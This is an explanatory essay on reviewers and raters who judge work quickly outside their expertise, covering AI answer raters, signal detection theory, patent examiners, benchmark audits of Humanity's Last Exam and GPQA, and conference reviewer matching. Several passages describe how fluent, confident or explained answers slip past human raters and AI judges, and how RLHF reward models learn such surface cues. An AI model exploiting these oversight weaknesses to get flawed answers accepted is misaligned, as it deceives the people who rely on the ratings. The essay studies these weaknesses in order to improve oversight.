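# Quick judgments by reviewers and raters outside their own field

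## What it means to judge quickly outside one's field

Patent examiners decide whether an invention is new, referees advise journals on which papers to print, moderators decide whether a post stays up, and paid raters grade the answers of AI systems. All of them are *overseers*, people who must accept, reject or rate someone else's work or an AI's output. They often have minutes or seconds to judge an item, which often concerns a subject, language or culture they do not know.

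A rater with no medical training might have four minutes to grade a chatbot's answer about cardiology. A user who takes a blood thinner for an irregular heartbeat has asked which painkiller is safe, and the chatbot has replied with three tidy paragraphs that recommend ibuprofen and warn against paracetamol. Doctors usually advise the reverse because ibuprofen adds to the risk of bleeding, but the rater can't tell that from anything on the screen. Raters do get questions like this. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives a niche cardiology question as an example of what contractors grading Google's Gemini could once skip. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* describes the December 2024 instructions that told them to rate whatever parts they understood.

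### Short of time, short of knowledge

With an extra hour, this rater could look up the two drugs and would probably catch the error, though she might still not know which of two conflicting web pages to believe. A cardiologist would catch it within the four minutes. So the rater lacks both time and knowledge, and an employer could supply either without the other. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists too little time with the material and gaps in training as separate things that keep an overseer from noticing a problem. The rater is a *generalist*, an overseer who knows the rules of the review but not the subject, language or culture of the item. The cardiologist, who knows the subject, is a *specialist*.

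Thompson and Tangen (2014), in *The Nature of Expertise in Fingerprint Matching*, varied both expertise and viewing time. They showed pairs of fingerprints to 20 court-practising examiners and 20 undergraduates for either 2 or 60 seconds and asked whether the prints matched. Across both time limits, the examiners were right 86.7% of the time and the students 64.3%. The longer viewing raised the examiners' accuracy by 19.5% and the students' by 6.8%. The students' small gain probably understates how much extra time would help a rater with a search engine, because fingerprint matching is a visual skill and the students could not look anything up in a minute.

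People are specialists only in particular fields, so a cardiologist grading an answer about contract law does so as a generalist. In *Expertise with unfamiliar objects is flexible to changes in task*, fingerprint experts beat novices at matching prints they saw for 400 milliseconds but did no better than novices with upside-down faces.

The missing knowledge may be technical, cultural or linguistic. A rater who meets unknown drug names usually notices that she lacks the knowledge to judge. A moderator can know every word of a post and still mistake a joke between friends for a threat, or miss a threat because it depends on a local nickname, and she then has no reason to slow down or ask for help. Raters can look up many drug interactions, but reference works help much less with a tone that only members of a community would recognize. A cardiology answer written in Tagalog may need one reviewer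 who knows cardiology and another who knows the language.

### Two errors and one misleading score

An overseer makes a *wrongful acceptance* by judging a flawed item sound, and a *wrongful rejection* by judging a sound item flawed. Papers on AI evaluation often call a wrongful acceptance a false positive, but the labels are reversed in papers that treat "flawed" rather than "correct" as the thing to detect.

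Suppose a specialist and a hurried generalist separately judge the same 1,000 items, of which 300 are flawed and 700 are sound. The error rates below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Invented figures | Specialist | Hurried generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed items wrongly accepted (of 300) | 30 (10%) | 135 (45%) |
| Sound items wrongly rejected (of 700) | 140 (20%) | 35 (5%) |
| Correct judgments (of 1,000) | 830 | 830 |
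| Flawed items among those accepted | 30 of 590 (5%) | 135 of 800 (17%) |

The specialist and the generalist both score 83%, but the generalist lets through four and a half times as many flawed items. A manager who tracked only accuracy would see no reason to pay for the specialist. Whether the difference matters depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a wrongful acceptance does ten times the harm of a wrongful rejection, as it might with medical advice, the specialist's errors do 440 units of harm and the generalist's do 1,385. If a wrongful rejection is ten times as harmful instead, the generalist's errors do much less harm than the specialist's, 485 units compared with 1,430.

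The same masking appears in real data with AI models as the judges. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models whether answers to questions about images were correct, showing the same answers with and without an explanation. With a plausible explanation, the models rejected wrong answers 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points less often, from a baseline of 42.4%. Accuracy fell by less than two points because the models also accepted correct answers more often. Gemma 3-27B's accuracy even rose, although it got worse at detecting wrong answers.

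### Discrimination and threshold

In signal detection theory, a branch of psychology and engineering, an overseer can wrongly accept more items because of either poorer discrimination or a higher threshold. The theory assumes that each item gives the overseer an impression of how wrong it looks. Flawed items look worse on average than sound ones, but the impressions overlap. *Discrimination* is the distance between the two averages, relative to the spread. The *threshold* is how wrong an item must look before the overseer rejects it. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed this framework for people who oversee AI, using the terms sensitivity and response bias.

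Both quantities come from two observed rates: H, the share of flawed items that the overseer rejects, and F, the share of sound items that she rejects. In the notation of *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), slightly simplified,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A larger d′ means better discrimination. A negative c means a readiness to reject, a positive c a readiness to accept.

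In the example, the specialist has a d′ of 2.12 and a c of −0.22, and the generalist has a d′ of 1.77 and a c of 0.76. The generalist is worse at telling sound items from flawed ones, but most of her extra wrongful acceptances come from her threshold. If she had kept her discrimination but used the specialist's threshold, she would have wrongly accepted about 40 flawed items instead of 135. She would also have wrongly rejected about 177 sound ones, and her accuracy would have dropped to 78%, so a manager who rewarded accuracy would have discouraged the change.

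An instruction can move a reviewer's threshold for rejecting work, but she needs knowledge, time or help to get better at telling flawed work from sound. The right threshold depends on how common flaws are and what is at stake in each judgment. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the standard rule, in which the threshold is the ratio of sound to flawed items multiplied by the ratio of what is at stake in judging a sound item to what is at stake in judging a flawed one. With 700 sound items, 300 flawed ones and equal stakes, she should reject an item only if her impression of it is at least 2.3 times as typical of flawed items as of sound ones. If a wrongful acceptance does ten times as much harm, the threshold falls to 0.23, and she should reject even an item that looks four times as typical of sound work as of flawed work.

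Training can shift a rater's threshold for saying yes without improving their ability to tell cases apart. Thompson, Tangen and Searston (2014) report in *Understanding expertise and non-analytic cognition in fingerprint discriminations made by humans* that new fingerprint trainees, after a five-week course or six months on the job, were no better than novices at telling matching prints from similar ones, but were more reluctant to declare a match. Trainees with an average of three and a half years' experience performed about as well as qualified experts. A short course for generalists could easily have the same early effect, and a supervisor who counted only wrongful acceptances would mistake the added caution for skill.

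The material presented with an item can also raise or lower the threshold for accepting it. In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, explanations made the models more likely to accept items, with no clear average change in discrimination. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite effect in five AI overseers that checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. The overseers rejected correct recommendations more often when given a more detailed account of how the assistant had reached them. In the most susceptible model, the rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%. The overseers caught nearly every real error throughout, but they always had the review that exposed it, whereas a generalist judging a cardiology answer has no comparable evidence to check against.

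### What haste does to a judgment

People who decide faster make more mistakes. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off and have measured it in choice tasks since 1911. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) reviews the dominant account, in which a person gathers noisy evidence bit by bit and answers once there is enough, so a faster answer rests on less evidence. (How much evidence is enough is a separate question from where to set the threshold between accepting and rejecting.) Accuracy stays at chance briefly, then climbs with time and levels off toward a ceiling. A deadline makes the judge answer while accuracy is still climbing. Missing knowledge can lower the ceiling itself, and more time won't make up for that. A test with a single time limit can't show whether a judge who does poorly needs more time or would do no better with it. In one experiment that Heitz describes,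 people with low and high working memory started at the same accuracy and reached the same ceiling, and differed only in how fast their accuracy rose.

It is less clear whether a deadline increases one of the two errors more than the other. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, had 760 Americans judge 32 news headlines each, about half of them with six seconds per headline. Accuracy was 69.6% with the limit and 72.7% without it. Time pressure made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones, but their threshold for calling a headline true did not detectably change. The pressure was mild, since six seconds was only slightly less than the median time people took without a limit in a pilot study. *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* offers tentative evidence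 that harsher limits increase one error more than the other. With two seconds per pair, accuracy fell to 58% for photographs of different people and appeared unchanged for photographs of the same person, but the difference between the two patterns narrowly missed statistical significance.

Raters outside their field may also decide quickly when nobody is rushing them, perhaps because they don't know what else to check. In one trial in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, novices took an average of 55 seconds to judge a pair of fingerprints, while experts took 108. Across all trials, novices declared a match for 24.6% of non-matching pairs, and experts never made this error. Novices also missed 34.2% of true matches, compared with 14.2% for experts.

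### Surface cues, and training on ratings

A rater outside her field can check how an answer reads. A *surface cue* is a feature that a person can see without understanding the content, such as length, fluency, formatting or a confident tone. Relying on such cues is reasonable where careful writers also tend to be right, because tidy prose is then some evidence of a sound answer. A cue becomes unreliable when a wrong answer can have it as easily as a right one.

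*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) summarizes research showing that people overestimate how factual assertive AI answers are and prefer answers that agree with them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answer without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Lay readers may have little to go on when they judge medical answers. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected answers from doctors and from a language model, and had four physicians sort the model's answers into high and low accuracy. Lay participants rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers. They also reported understanding the low-accuracy answers better, at 4.56 on a five-point scale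 against 4.32 for the doctors'. Length cannot explain this, since the word counts did not differ significantly. Participants may have rated the low-accuracy answers so highly because they felt they understood them, but the experiment did not test that. The model is long out of date, but lay readers may still have the same difficulty.

Such judgments can affect later answers when they are used in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a method of training a model to give answers that people prefer. Raters typically see two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those choices, and then adjust the first model to earn high scores from it. The reward model scores far more answers than any person reads, and it learns to favor whatever features went along with the raters' approval. *Reward Bias Substitution*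 (2026) notes that longer answers are over-represented among those that annotators chose, so a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Similarly, a rater who chooses the ibuprofen answer for its tidy paragraphs helps train the reward model to favor tidy paragraphs.

### The reviewers' minutes

Giving every item to a specialist with plenty of time would remove most of these problems, but there is usually too little reviewer time to do this. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) expresses the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. Ten reviewers who each work six hours a day have 3,600 minutes between them. If a proper review takes 12 minutes, they can do 300 a day. If 1,000 items arrive that day, either 700 go unread or each gets 3.6 minutes.

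Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis. The arithmetic is hardly in doubt, but someone still needs to measure how much worse review gets as reviewers have less time. He cites patent examiners, who search less, grant more and grant patents of lower average validity when promotion cuts their hours per application. Hiring helps for a while, and Naito calculates that if the load grows by 30% a year, doubling a fixed capacity delays overload by 2.6 years.

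The usual solution is *triage*, a fast first decision that accepts an item, rejects it or sends it on for closer review. If the generalist in the invented example spends one minute on each of the 1,000 items and sends on the 200 she would have rejected, the first pass takes 1,000 minutes and the full reviews take 2,400, which fits within the day. But the 135 flawed items she accepts never reach a second reader. With the specialist's stricter threshold she would catch most of them, but she would send on about 437 items, and their full reviews alone would take more than 5,200 minutes. A shortage of time therefore pushes the threshold toward acceptance, even when everyone would prefer caution. This calculation also treats all ten reviewers as interchangeable. If only two of them know cardiology, they have 720 minutes between them, enough for 60 full reviews.

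AI developers face the same limits, and on some tasks even the best specialist may struggle to judge a model's work. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot readily judge unaided. For instance, a second model may criticise the first one's answer, or two models may argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. The hope is that a person who could not have found a flaw alone can recognise it once a model points it out. The rater with the ibuprofen answer might see a note beside the second paragraph saying that the drug raises the risk of bleeding, and she would then have to decide within her four minutes whether to believe it.

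## Short of time or short of knowledge: patents, Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA

The rater with the ibuprofen answer lacks both time and knowledge, so we can't tell from her mistakes which shortage does more damage. Other reviewers come closer to lacking only one. When US patent examiners are promoted, they stay in their field but get fewer hours per application. The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark for AI models, held graduate degrees and were allowed to stop checking an answer after about five minutes. The people who tried out the questions for GPQA, another benchmark, had more than half an hour and access to the web, but no training in the subject.

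### Patent examiners who lose hours

An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office belongs to an art unit, a group of eight to fifteen people who cover one technology. Her supervisor assigns applications within the unit largely at random. For each one, she searches the *prior art* (earlier patents and publications), compares it with what the applicant claims to have invented, and writes to the applicant with her objections. An application takes her 19 hours on average, often spread over several years.

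The patent office sets an examiner's hours per application by field and pay grade. For an application in artificial intelligence, an examiner gets 45.1 hours at grade GS-7 and 23.4 at GS-14. For one in compound tools, the figures are 19.7 and 10.2. Each promotion cuts the allowance by roughly 10 to 15%. Examiners earn credits for a first decision and for closing a case, and the office presses them to meet a quota every two weeks, so spending extra hours on one application leaves fewer for others.

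Under US law, an application counts as valid until the examiner sets out a reason to reject it, so if she runs out of time without finding one, she must grant the patent. Granting needs almost no written justification. The slowest rejection to write is for obviousness, because she has to argue that a skilled person would have thought to combine several earlier documents. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, therefore predicted that examiners with fewer hours would grant more patents, rather than make more wrong grants and wrong rejections alike.

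They tested this on about 1.16 million applications that nearly 9,000 examiners closed between 2002 and 2012. In simplified form, their model is

grant = examiner + year + grade + experience + error,

where each term shifts the estimated probability that an application succeeds. The examiner term absorbs any lasting leniency or strictness, so the grade term reflects how the same person behaves before and after a promotion.

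A promoted examiner has usually also been in the job longer, and long service alone might make people lenient. But examiners spend different lengths of time at each grade, which lets Frakes and Wasserman estimate the two effects separately. They grouped experience into two-year blocks because their model already includes the examiner and the calendar year, which together determine her exact years of service. They found that grant rates jumped at each promotion and eventually drifted down again while the examiner stayed at the same grade. From the ninth year at GS-14, the rate was more than five percentage points below its level when the examiner reached that grade. So long service did not make these examiners steadily more lenient. Higher pay doesn't explain the jumps either, since examiners also get raises within a grade, with no cut in the hours allotted per application.

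| Measure | Average, all grades | Change from GS-7 to GS-14, in points | Same change with experience separated out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications that succeed | 67.8% | +18.6 | +10.3 |
| Obviousness as a share of rejection types | 45.4% | −5.0 | −4.6 |
| Share of cited prior art that the examiner supplied | 54.6% | −5.1 | −2.0 |
| US patents that also succeeded in both Europe and Japan | 44.2% | not estimated | −7.0 |

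The rise in grants is substantial even on the smaller estimate. The evidence on searching is weaker. The authors call their measure of it crude, because it counts who supplied the citations in issued patents and leaves out searches that ended in a rejection. The measure also falls by only two points once experience is separated out.

Nobody knows which of these patents were valid, so Frakes and Wasserman checked whether the European and Japanese patent offices, which apply similar standards and spend more on each application, had granted patents on the same inventions. Their sample was 172,103 US patents whose owners had also applied to both offices. Patents an examiner granted at GS-14 were seven percentage points less likely to have been granted by both foreign offices than those she granted at GS-7. She would have granted many of the GS-14 patents even with more time, so the ones she granted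 only because she had less time must be worse than the average suggests. A foreign refusal is still only a rough sign that a US patent is invalid.

Examiners might instead grant more patents after promotion because they are supervised less and put in less effort. Partway through GS-13, they gain the right to sign some decisions alone, and at GS-14 they can sign all of them. But grants also rose at earlier promotions, which bring no formal change in supervision. The drop in rejections was also clearest for obviousness, the kind that takes longest, and examiners who were slacking would have little reason to cut back on those in particular. Frakes and Wasserman concede that supervisors may informally relax their checks at the lower grades as well.

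Frakes and Wasserman calculate that if every examiner got as many hours per application as a GS-7 examiner, the office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year. That figure uses their larger estimates, which don't separate out the effect of experience. Given Naito's limit on reviewer time, the extra hours would require more staff or leave more applications waiting. By their rough calculation, lower litigation costs would more than cover the added payroll. They also suspect that an agency may set hours too low because its backlog is much easier to see than its bad patents.

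This result differs from that of the headline experiment by Sultan and colleagues, in which time pressure didn't detectably shift people's threshold. This is probably because calling a headline true takes no more effort than calling it false, whereas a patent examiner can grant a patent with little writing but may need hours of work to reject an application. If so, the direction of a hurried reviewer's errors depends heavily on which verdict is easier to reach and what happens if she doesn't reach one.

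### Humanity's Last Exam and the five-minute rule

The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) also had an easy way to approve a question. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built this set of 2,500 expert-written questions to be too hard for the AI models of the time (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). Each question came with an answer and a rationale, a short explanation of why the answer is right. Question writers competed for a share of $500,000 in prizes.

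Before a person reviewed a question, the submission system tested it on several leading models. All of them had to get an exact-answer question wrong, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. About 13,000 questions passed, out of more than 70,000 attempts.

Human review then ran in two rounds. Reviewers chose submissions from their own domains. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, with scores and suggestions for the author. In the second, organizers and reviewers picked the final set from questions that had scored well.

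The guidelines asked for an "objectively correct, univocal answer", but reviewers did not have to verify the full accuracy of a rationale if that would take "more than 5 minutes" or if they lacked the "knowledge/context" to do so. The second exemption means that HLE reviewers may have been short of knowledge as well as time. A reviewer with a doctorate in plant biology, for example, may be a generalist on a question about hospital pharmacy, even if both fields are listed on the form under the life sciences.

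One such question asked how long a single-dose ampule stays usable after opening in a sterile environment. HLE's answer was one hour. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the US pharmacy standard and concluded that the one-hour limit applies to vials, while staff should use an ampule immediately. An independent expert agreed. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025), a forum post, quotes FutureHouse's warning that an online slide deck can mislead readers into accepting the one-hour limit for ampules. AI research tools often reproduce HLE's answer because of that deck. A hurried reviewer could easily have found the same deck within five minutes and approved the question with more confidence than if she had looked nothing up.

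### Two audits, two error rates

FutureHouse examined HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in 2025. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how an AI agent called Crow searched the literature for evidence on each answer, and independent subject experts also took part. FutureHouse reported that peer-reviewed work directly contradicted 29 ± 3.7% of the answers. Published work supported about half, and the remaining fifth or so depended on interpretation.

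The HLE team responded with its own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, and reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Phan and colleagues put disagreement at 15.4% for the whole public set.

Much of the gap between 29% and 18% comes from how many experts must object before an answer counts as wrong. The HLE team calculated that its own figure would rise from 18% to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough, a rule it considers close to FutureHouse's method. That accounts for seven of the eleven points and brings the HLE figure to roughly the lower edge of FutureHouse's range. Counting a single objection catches errors that only one person on the panel knows enough to see, but it also includes every mistaken objection, so the true error rate could be above or below 25%.

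The rest of the gap may reflect what each team checked. The HLE team included health questions and measured whether experts agreed with each answer, while FutureHouse checked whether published evidence contradicted it. An expert can accept an answer that an obscure paper contradicts, or reject one that no paper addresses.

The HLE team also argues that its disagreement rate is normal for expert-level material, noting that physicians often disagree about complex health topics. This is a fair defense of an answer that depends on clinical judgment, but a weaker one for HLE, whose guidelines required one objectively correct answer. A question on which experts disagree breaks that rule even if the official answer is defensible.

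*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later and much stricter check, covered all 2,500 questions. It combined outside experts, repeated attempts by AI models and a final decision by the team's own specialists at the Chinese company Alibaba. The team passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. A question could miss the first group because its wording was ambiguous or because settling it needed expertise the team lacked, so the results do not show that 73% of HLE's answers are false.

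### How a filter for hard questions collects wrong answers

Some of these errors arose before the reviewers saw the questions. The first filter kept questions on which the models' answers differed from the author's. That happens when a question is too hard for the models, but also when the models are right and the author is wrong, so questions with wrong official answers were likely to pass.

Suppose authors draft 2,000 questions, of which 100 have a wrong official answer. The models fail 15% of the 1,900 sound questions, so 285 of those get through. They are also marked wrong on 95 of the 100 flawed questions, and give the same wrong answer as the author on the other five. The filter passes 380 questions, of which 95, or 25%, have a wrong official answer. That is five times the original 5%, before any reviewer has seen a question. These numbers are invented, but the filter here passes 19%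 of drafts, close to HLE's 13,000 out of 70,000 attempts.

The effect grows as models improve. If the models failed only 5% of the sound questions, 95 sound and 95 flawed ones would get through, so half of the surviving questions would be flawed. A reviewer who still assumed that about one question in twenty was flawed would accept far too many flawed ones.

FutureHouse also blames the incentive to write questions that the models would get wrong, which it says produced "gotcha" questions that confused both question writers and reviewers. One question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002 as a share of terrestrial matter, and the listed answer was oganesson. Scientists have made only five atoms of oganesson, and FutureHouse points to predictions that it would be a solid rather than a gas.

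The results on corrected questions are some evidence that right answers on HLE had been marked wrong. Zhai and colleagues found that eight models scored 30 to 40 points higher after correction on questions whose original wording or answer was faulty, compared with 7 to 10 points higher across the benchmark. Some of that gain could come from clearer wording. The team also used models' solutions as supporting evidence when correcting questions, which may have biased some corrected answers toward those that models tend to give.

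The same disagreement can help to find errors if someone follows it up. *A Multidimensional Evaluation of Statistical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used 73 multiple-choice questions from existing statistics exams, and checked the original exam materials for every question that no more than one model had answered correctly. This check found two wrong official answers, both in a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. The other flagged questions were hard, relied on images or referred to other questions that the models couldn't see. HLE required this sign of a possible error before it would consider a question, but then asked reviewers for only a few minutes of checking.

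### GPQA: half an hour and the web

More time would probably have exposed some of HLE's errors, at least where the reviewer knew the field. GPQA gives an idea of how much extra time helps people who don't. In November 2023, David Rein and colleagues introduced this benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They wanted the questions to be "Google-proof", meaning that a capable person from another field could not answer them by searching.

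To test this, they gave the questions to *validators* inside and outside the subject. *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark*, a critical commentary, describes the outside validators as doctoral candidates in other fields, whom the benchmark's authors called highly skilled and paid to try hard.

| GPQA human baseline, 2023 | Outsiders | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Doctoral level, in another field | Doctoral level, in the question's field |
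| Time and tools | More than 30 minutes, unrestricted web | Not comparable |
| Correct answers | 34% | 65% (74% after discounting identified mistakes) |

These figures come from Steel.dev's *General reasoning benchmark*. With four options per question, blind guessing would score 25%. After half an hour of searching, the outsiders scored only nine points above that, while the specialists scored 40 points above it. An outsider can look up each term in a question about quantum states and still not know which equation applies or whether a search result answers a slightly different question.

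The specialists' score also limits how far their answers can be treated as correct. They missed more than a third of the questions, and about a quarter even after the authors discounted the specialists' evident mistakes. Some of the remaining misses may be due to errors in the official answers, and others may only show how narrow expertise is. In HLE, likewise, a reviewer's disagreement with an answer doesn't prove it wrong.

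All these figures describe people in 2023. They don't measure current AI systems, or how well an outsider would do today with help from one. By December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 92.9% on the hardest 198 questions, according to UK Government BEIS's *GPQA*.

### What each case isolates

The patent study isolates the effect of time best because it follows the same examiner in the same field before and after she loses hours. But a GS-14 examiner still has at least ten hours per application, so the data don't show how she would judge one in four minutes. Grant rates alone also can't reveal wrongful rejections. With more time, an examiner might reject more bad applications and also some good ones she would otherwise have granted, and both would lower the rate. The European and Japanese results suggest that most of the extra rejections would be of bad applications, but they cover only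 patents that the US office granted.

HLE shows what can get past qualified reviewers who are allowed to stop early. Its results don't reveal how many of the errors the five-minute rule caused, because no group of reviewers had an hour for the same questions, some reviewers lacked the relevant knowledge, and the filter had already raised the share of wrong answers. The audits also cover only questions that made it into the benchmark, so they miss any sound questions that reviewers rejected.

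GPQA comes closest to isolating the effect of missing knowledge, since its outsiders were able, motivated and in no great hurry. But its questions were written to make such people fail, so their 34% score is little evidence of how they would do on everyday material. The outsiders also had to find an answer themselves, whereas most overseers judge an answer they are given. That may be easier, or the answer may mislead them. Some later experiments are closer to the overseer's task, such as those in *Confirmation bias* (2025), where participants see an AI's answer and then search online for 20 minutes.

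A cleaner test would give specialists and outsiders the same items under short and long time limits, with the right answers known in advance. The fingerprint experiment by Thompson and Tangen had that design, and extra time helped the examiners more than the students. If patents and pharmacy questions follow the same pattern, an employer who can pay for one extra hour should usually give it to the specialist.

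## Conference reviewers assigned papers outside their field

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, which review full papers as journals do in other sciences. Large conferences try to send every paper to a specialist, but they receive too many papers for anyone to pick the reviewers by hand, so software does most of the matching. At the 2022 meeting of AAAI, one of the biggest conferences on artificial intelligence, one stage of review assigned 8,450 papers to 3,145 people. When the software gets a match wrong, an expert in one area of the field has to review a paper from another area as a generalist.

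### How the software picks reviewers

*Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) describes three kinds of information that the software usually uses. It compares the text of each submission with the reviewer's past papers, and checks whether the reviewer and the authors ticked the same subject areas on a form. It also uses *bids*, in which reviewers mark the submissions they would like to review.

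A formula then turns all this into one similarity score for every possible pair of reviewer and paper. AAAI's basic formula in 2022 was

S = (0.75 T + 0.25 K)^(1/B),

where T is the text similarity and K the overlap in subject areas, both between 0 and 1. B depends on the bid: 0.05 for "not willing", 1 for no bid, 2.5 for "willing" and 4 for "eager". Take a middling pair with T = 0.6 and K = 0.2, so that the bracket comes to 0.5. If the reviewer made no bid, the score stays at 0.5. If she was eager, it rises to 0.84, and if she was unwilling, it drops to about one in a million. An eager reviewer with a middling record therefore outranks a silent one whose past work alone would earn 0.8. That makes sense if she knows the topic better than her publications suggest, but she may only be curious about it. Other conferences have used quite different formulas. According to Saveski and colleagues,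 organizers choose the weights by looking over a handful of the resulting matches.

Finally, the software looks for the set of assignments with the highest total score. In symbols, it maximizes

Σ Z(r,p) × S(r,p),

where Z(r,p) is 1 if reviewer r gets paper p and 0 if not. Every paper must get a fixed number of reviewers, no reviewer may get more than a set number of papers, and nobody may review a paper by a close colleague or anyone else with whom they have a conflict of interest.

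The assignment with the highest total can still be bad for an individual paper. In the invented example below, each paper needs one reviewer and each reviewer takes one paper.

| Invented similarity scores | Translation paper | Image recognition paper | Privacy paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation researcher | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Vision researcher | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Speech researcher | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

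There are six ways to assign these papers. The highest total score is 1.9, which comes from giving the translation and image papers to their own specialists and the privacy paper to the speech researcher, at 0.1. The second-highest is 1.8, which comes from giving the image paper to the translation researcher, the privacy paper to the vision researcher and the translation paper to the speech researcher, each at 0.6. The software picks the assignment with the highest total, so the privacy paper goes to a reviewer who knows next to nothing about privacy.

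This can happen at real conferences too. Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues (2023), in *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem*, cite earlier work showing that the method may give some papers only irrelevant reviewers even when a more balanced assignment exists. Other algorithms are designed to balance the assignment. Which approach is better depends on how much review quality falls as the match gets worse. Adding up the scores gives a move from 0.1 to 0.2 the same weight as a move from 0.8 to 0.9. If a reviewer at 0.6 would catch most of what a reviewer at 0.9 catches, while a reviewer at 0.1 would catch almost nothing, the balanced assignment is clearly better.

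### How often the similarity scores are wrong

The example assumes that the scores are correct. Stelmakh and colleagues tested how accurate real scores are. They asked 58 computer scientists to recall five to ten papers they had read in the past year and rate how qualified they were to review each one, which produced 477 ratings. The scale ran from 1 ("I am not qualified to review this paper") to 5 (having the background to evaluate every aspect of it). They encouraged participants to include papers for which a computer might misjudge their expertise, such as a paper on how information spreads through social networks, which might look like a good match for an information theorist who knows little about the subject.

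The team then gave several matching algorithms up to 20 recent papers by each participant. Given two papers on which a participant had rated herself, an algorithm had to pick the one she was better qualified to review, so guessing would be wrong half the time. In the easy comparisons, she had rated herself 4 or higher on one paper and 2 or lower on the other. In the hard ones, she had given herself two different ratings, both 4 or higher.

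| Algorithm | What it compares | Errors, easy (261 comparisons) | Errors, hard (417 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPMS | Shared words, with rare words counting more | 20% | 38% |
| TPMS with full texts | The same, but on whole papers instead of titles and abstracts | 16% | 36% |
| ELMo | General-purpose language representations | 30% | 43% |
| ACL | Representations trained on abstracts about language processing | 22% | 38% |
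| SPECTER | Representations trained on which papers cite which | 15% | 43% |
| SPECTER+MFR | The same, with several representations per paper | 12% | 40% |

Errors in the easy comparisons do more damage than errors in the hard ones, because they send papers to people who can't judge them rather than just swapping one well-qualified reviewer for another. Even the best algorithm got about one in eight of the easy comparisons wrong. With so few participants, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 19%. About 40% of the participants also came from a single university, Carnegie Mellon.

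The error rates at a real conference could be lower, because the participants had been encouraged to supply tricky papers, or higher, because software that picks the highest scores will tend to pick pairs whose scores are too high by mistake. The easiest improvement may be to give the software more text from each paper. TPMS, a simple word-counting method from 2013, did about as well overall with full texts as the best of the newer algorithms, which could only use titles and abstracts. Including more than about eight of a reviewer's past papers didn't help much.

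### What a lottery revealed about other ways of matching

A conference could compare two matching formulas by running both, but that would require many extra reviews from people who are already overloaded. Saveski and colleagues found a less demanding way, which relies on randomness that some conferences had added to their matching to prevent fraud. Investigators had uncovered rings of reviewers who arranged to get one another's papers and then praised them. With random matching, no reviewer could be sure of getting any particular paper. The chance of any given match was at most 52% at AAAI in 2022 and at most 50% at TPDP, a 2021 workshop on differential privacy with 95 papers and 35 reviewers.

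Because chance had decided many of the matches, the researchers could estimate what other formulas would have produced. Suppose a reviewer had a 25% chance of getting a paper in the lottery and would have had a 50% chance under a different formula. If she got the paper, her review counts double in the estimate for that formula. Reviews that the other formula would have made less likely count for less. For matches that could never have come up in the lottery, the researchers worked out the best and worst plausible results.

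TPDP had given text similarity and bids equal weight. Raising the weight on text to between 75 and 90% would have brought in reviewers who rated their own expertise higher. Above 90%, the matches differed too much from those in the lottery for a firm estimate. AAAI had put 75% of the weight on text and 25% on subject areas. Relying mainly on subject areas would have made its matches worse, while putting more weight on text had no clear effect. There was some evidence that AAAI would have done slightly better with more weight on enthusiastic bids, but TPDP would have done better with less weight on bids, so the study doesn't support a general rule about bids. The lottery lowered reviewers' expertise only a little, which is useful for conferences worried about fraud to know.

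These signals track expertise only loosely. In one check, the study's researchers compared pairs of reviews in which one reviewer was at least as good a match as the other on every signal and better on at least one. The better match reported at least as much expertise as the worse one in 80% of pairs at TPDP and 76% at AAAI. In the rest, the worse match reported more. Even the 80% overstates how well the signals track expertise, because ties counted as successes and TPDP's four-step scale made ties more likely.

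The study measured quality throughout by reviewers' own reports of their expertise and confidence. Organizers can use the results to see which formula finds reviewers who feel comfortable with their assigned papers, but the study did not test whether those reviewers make fewer mistakes.

### RATE and MERIT

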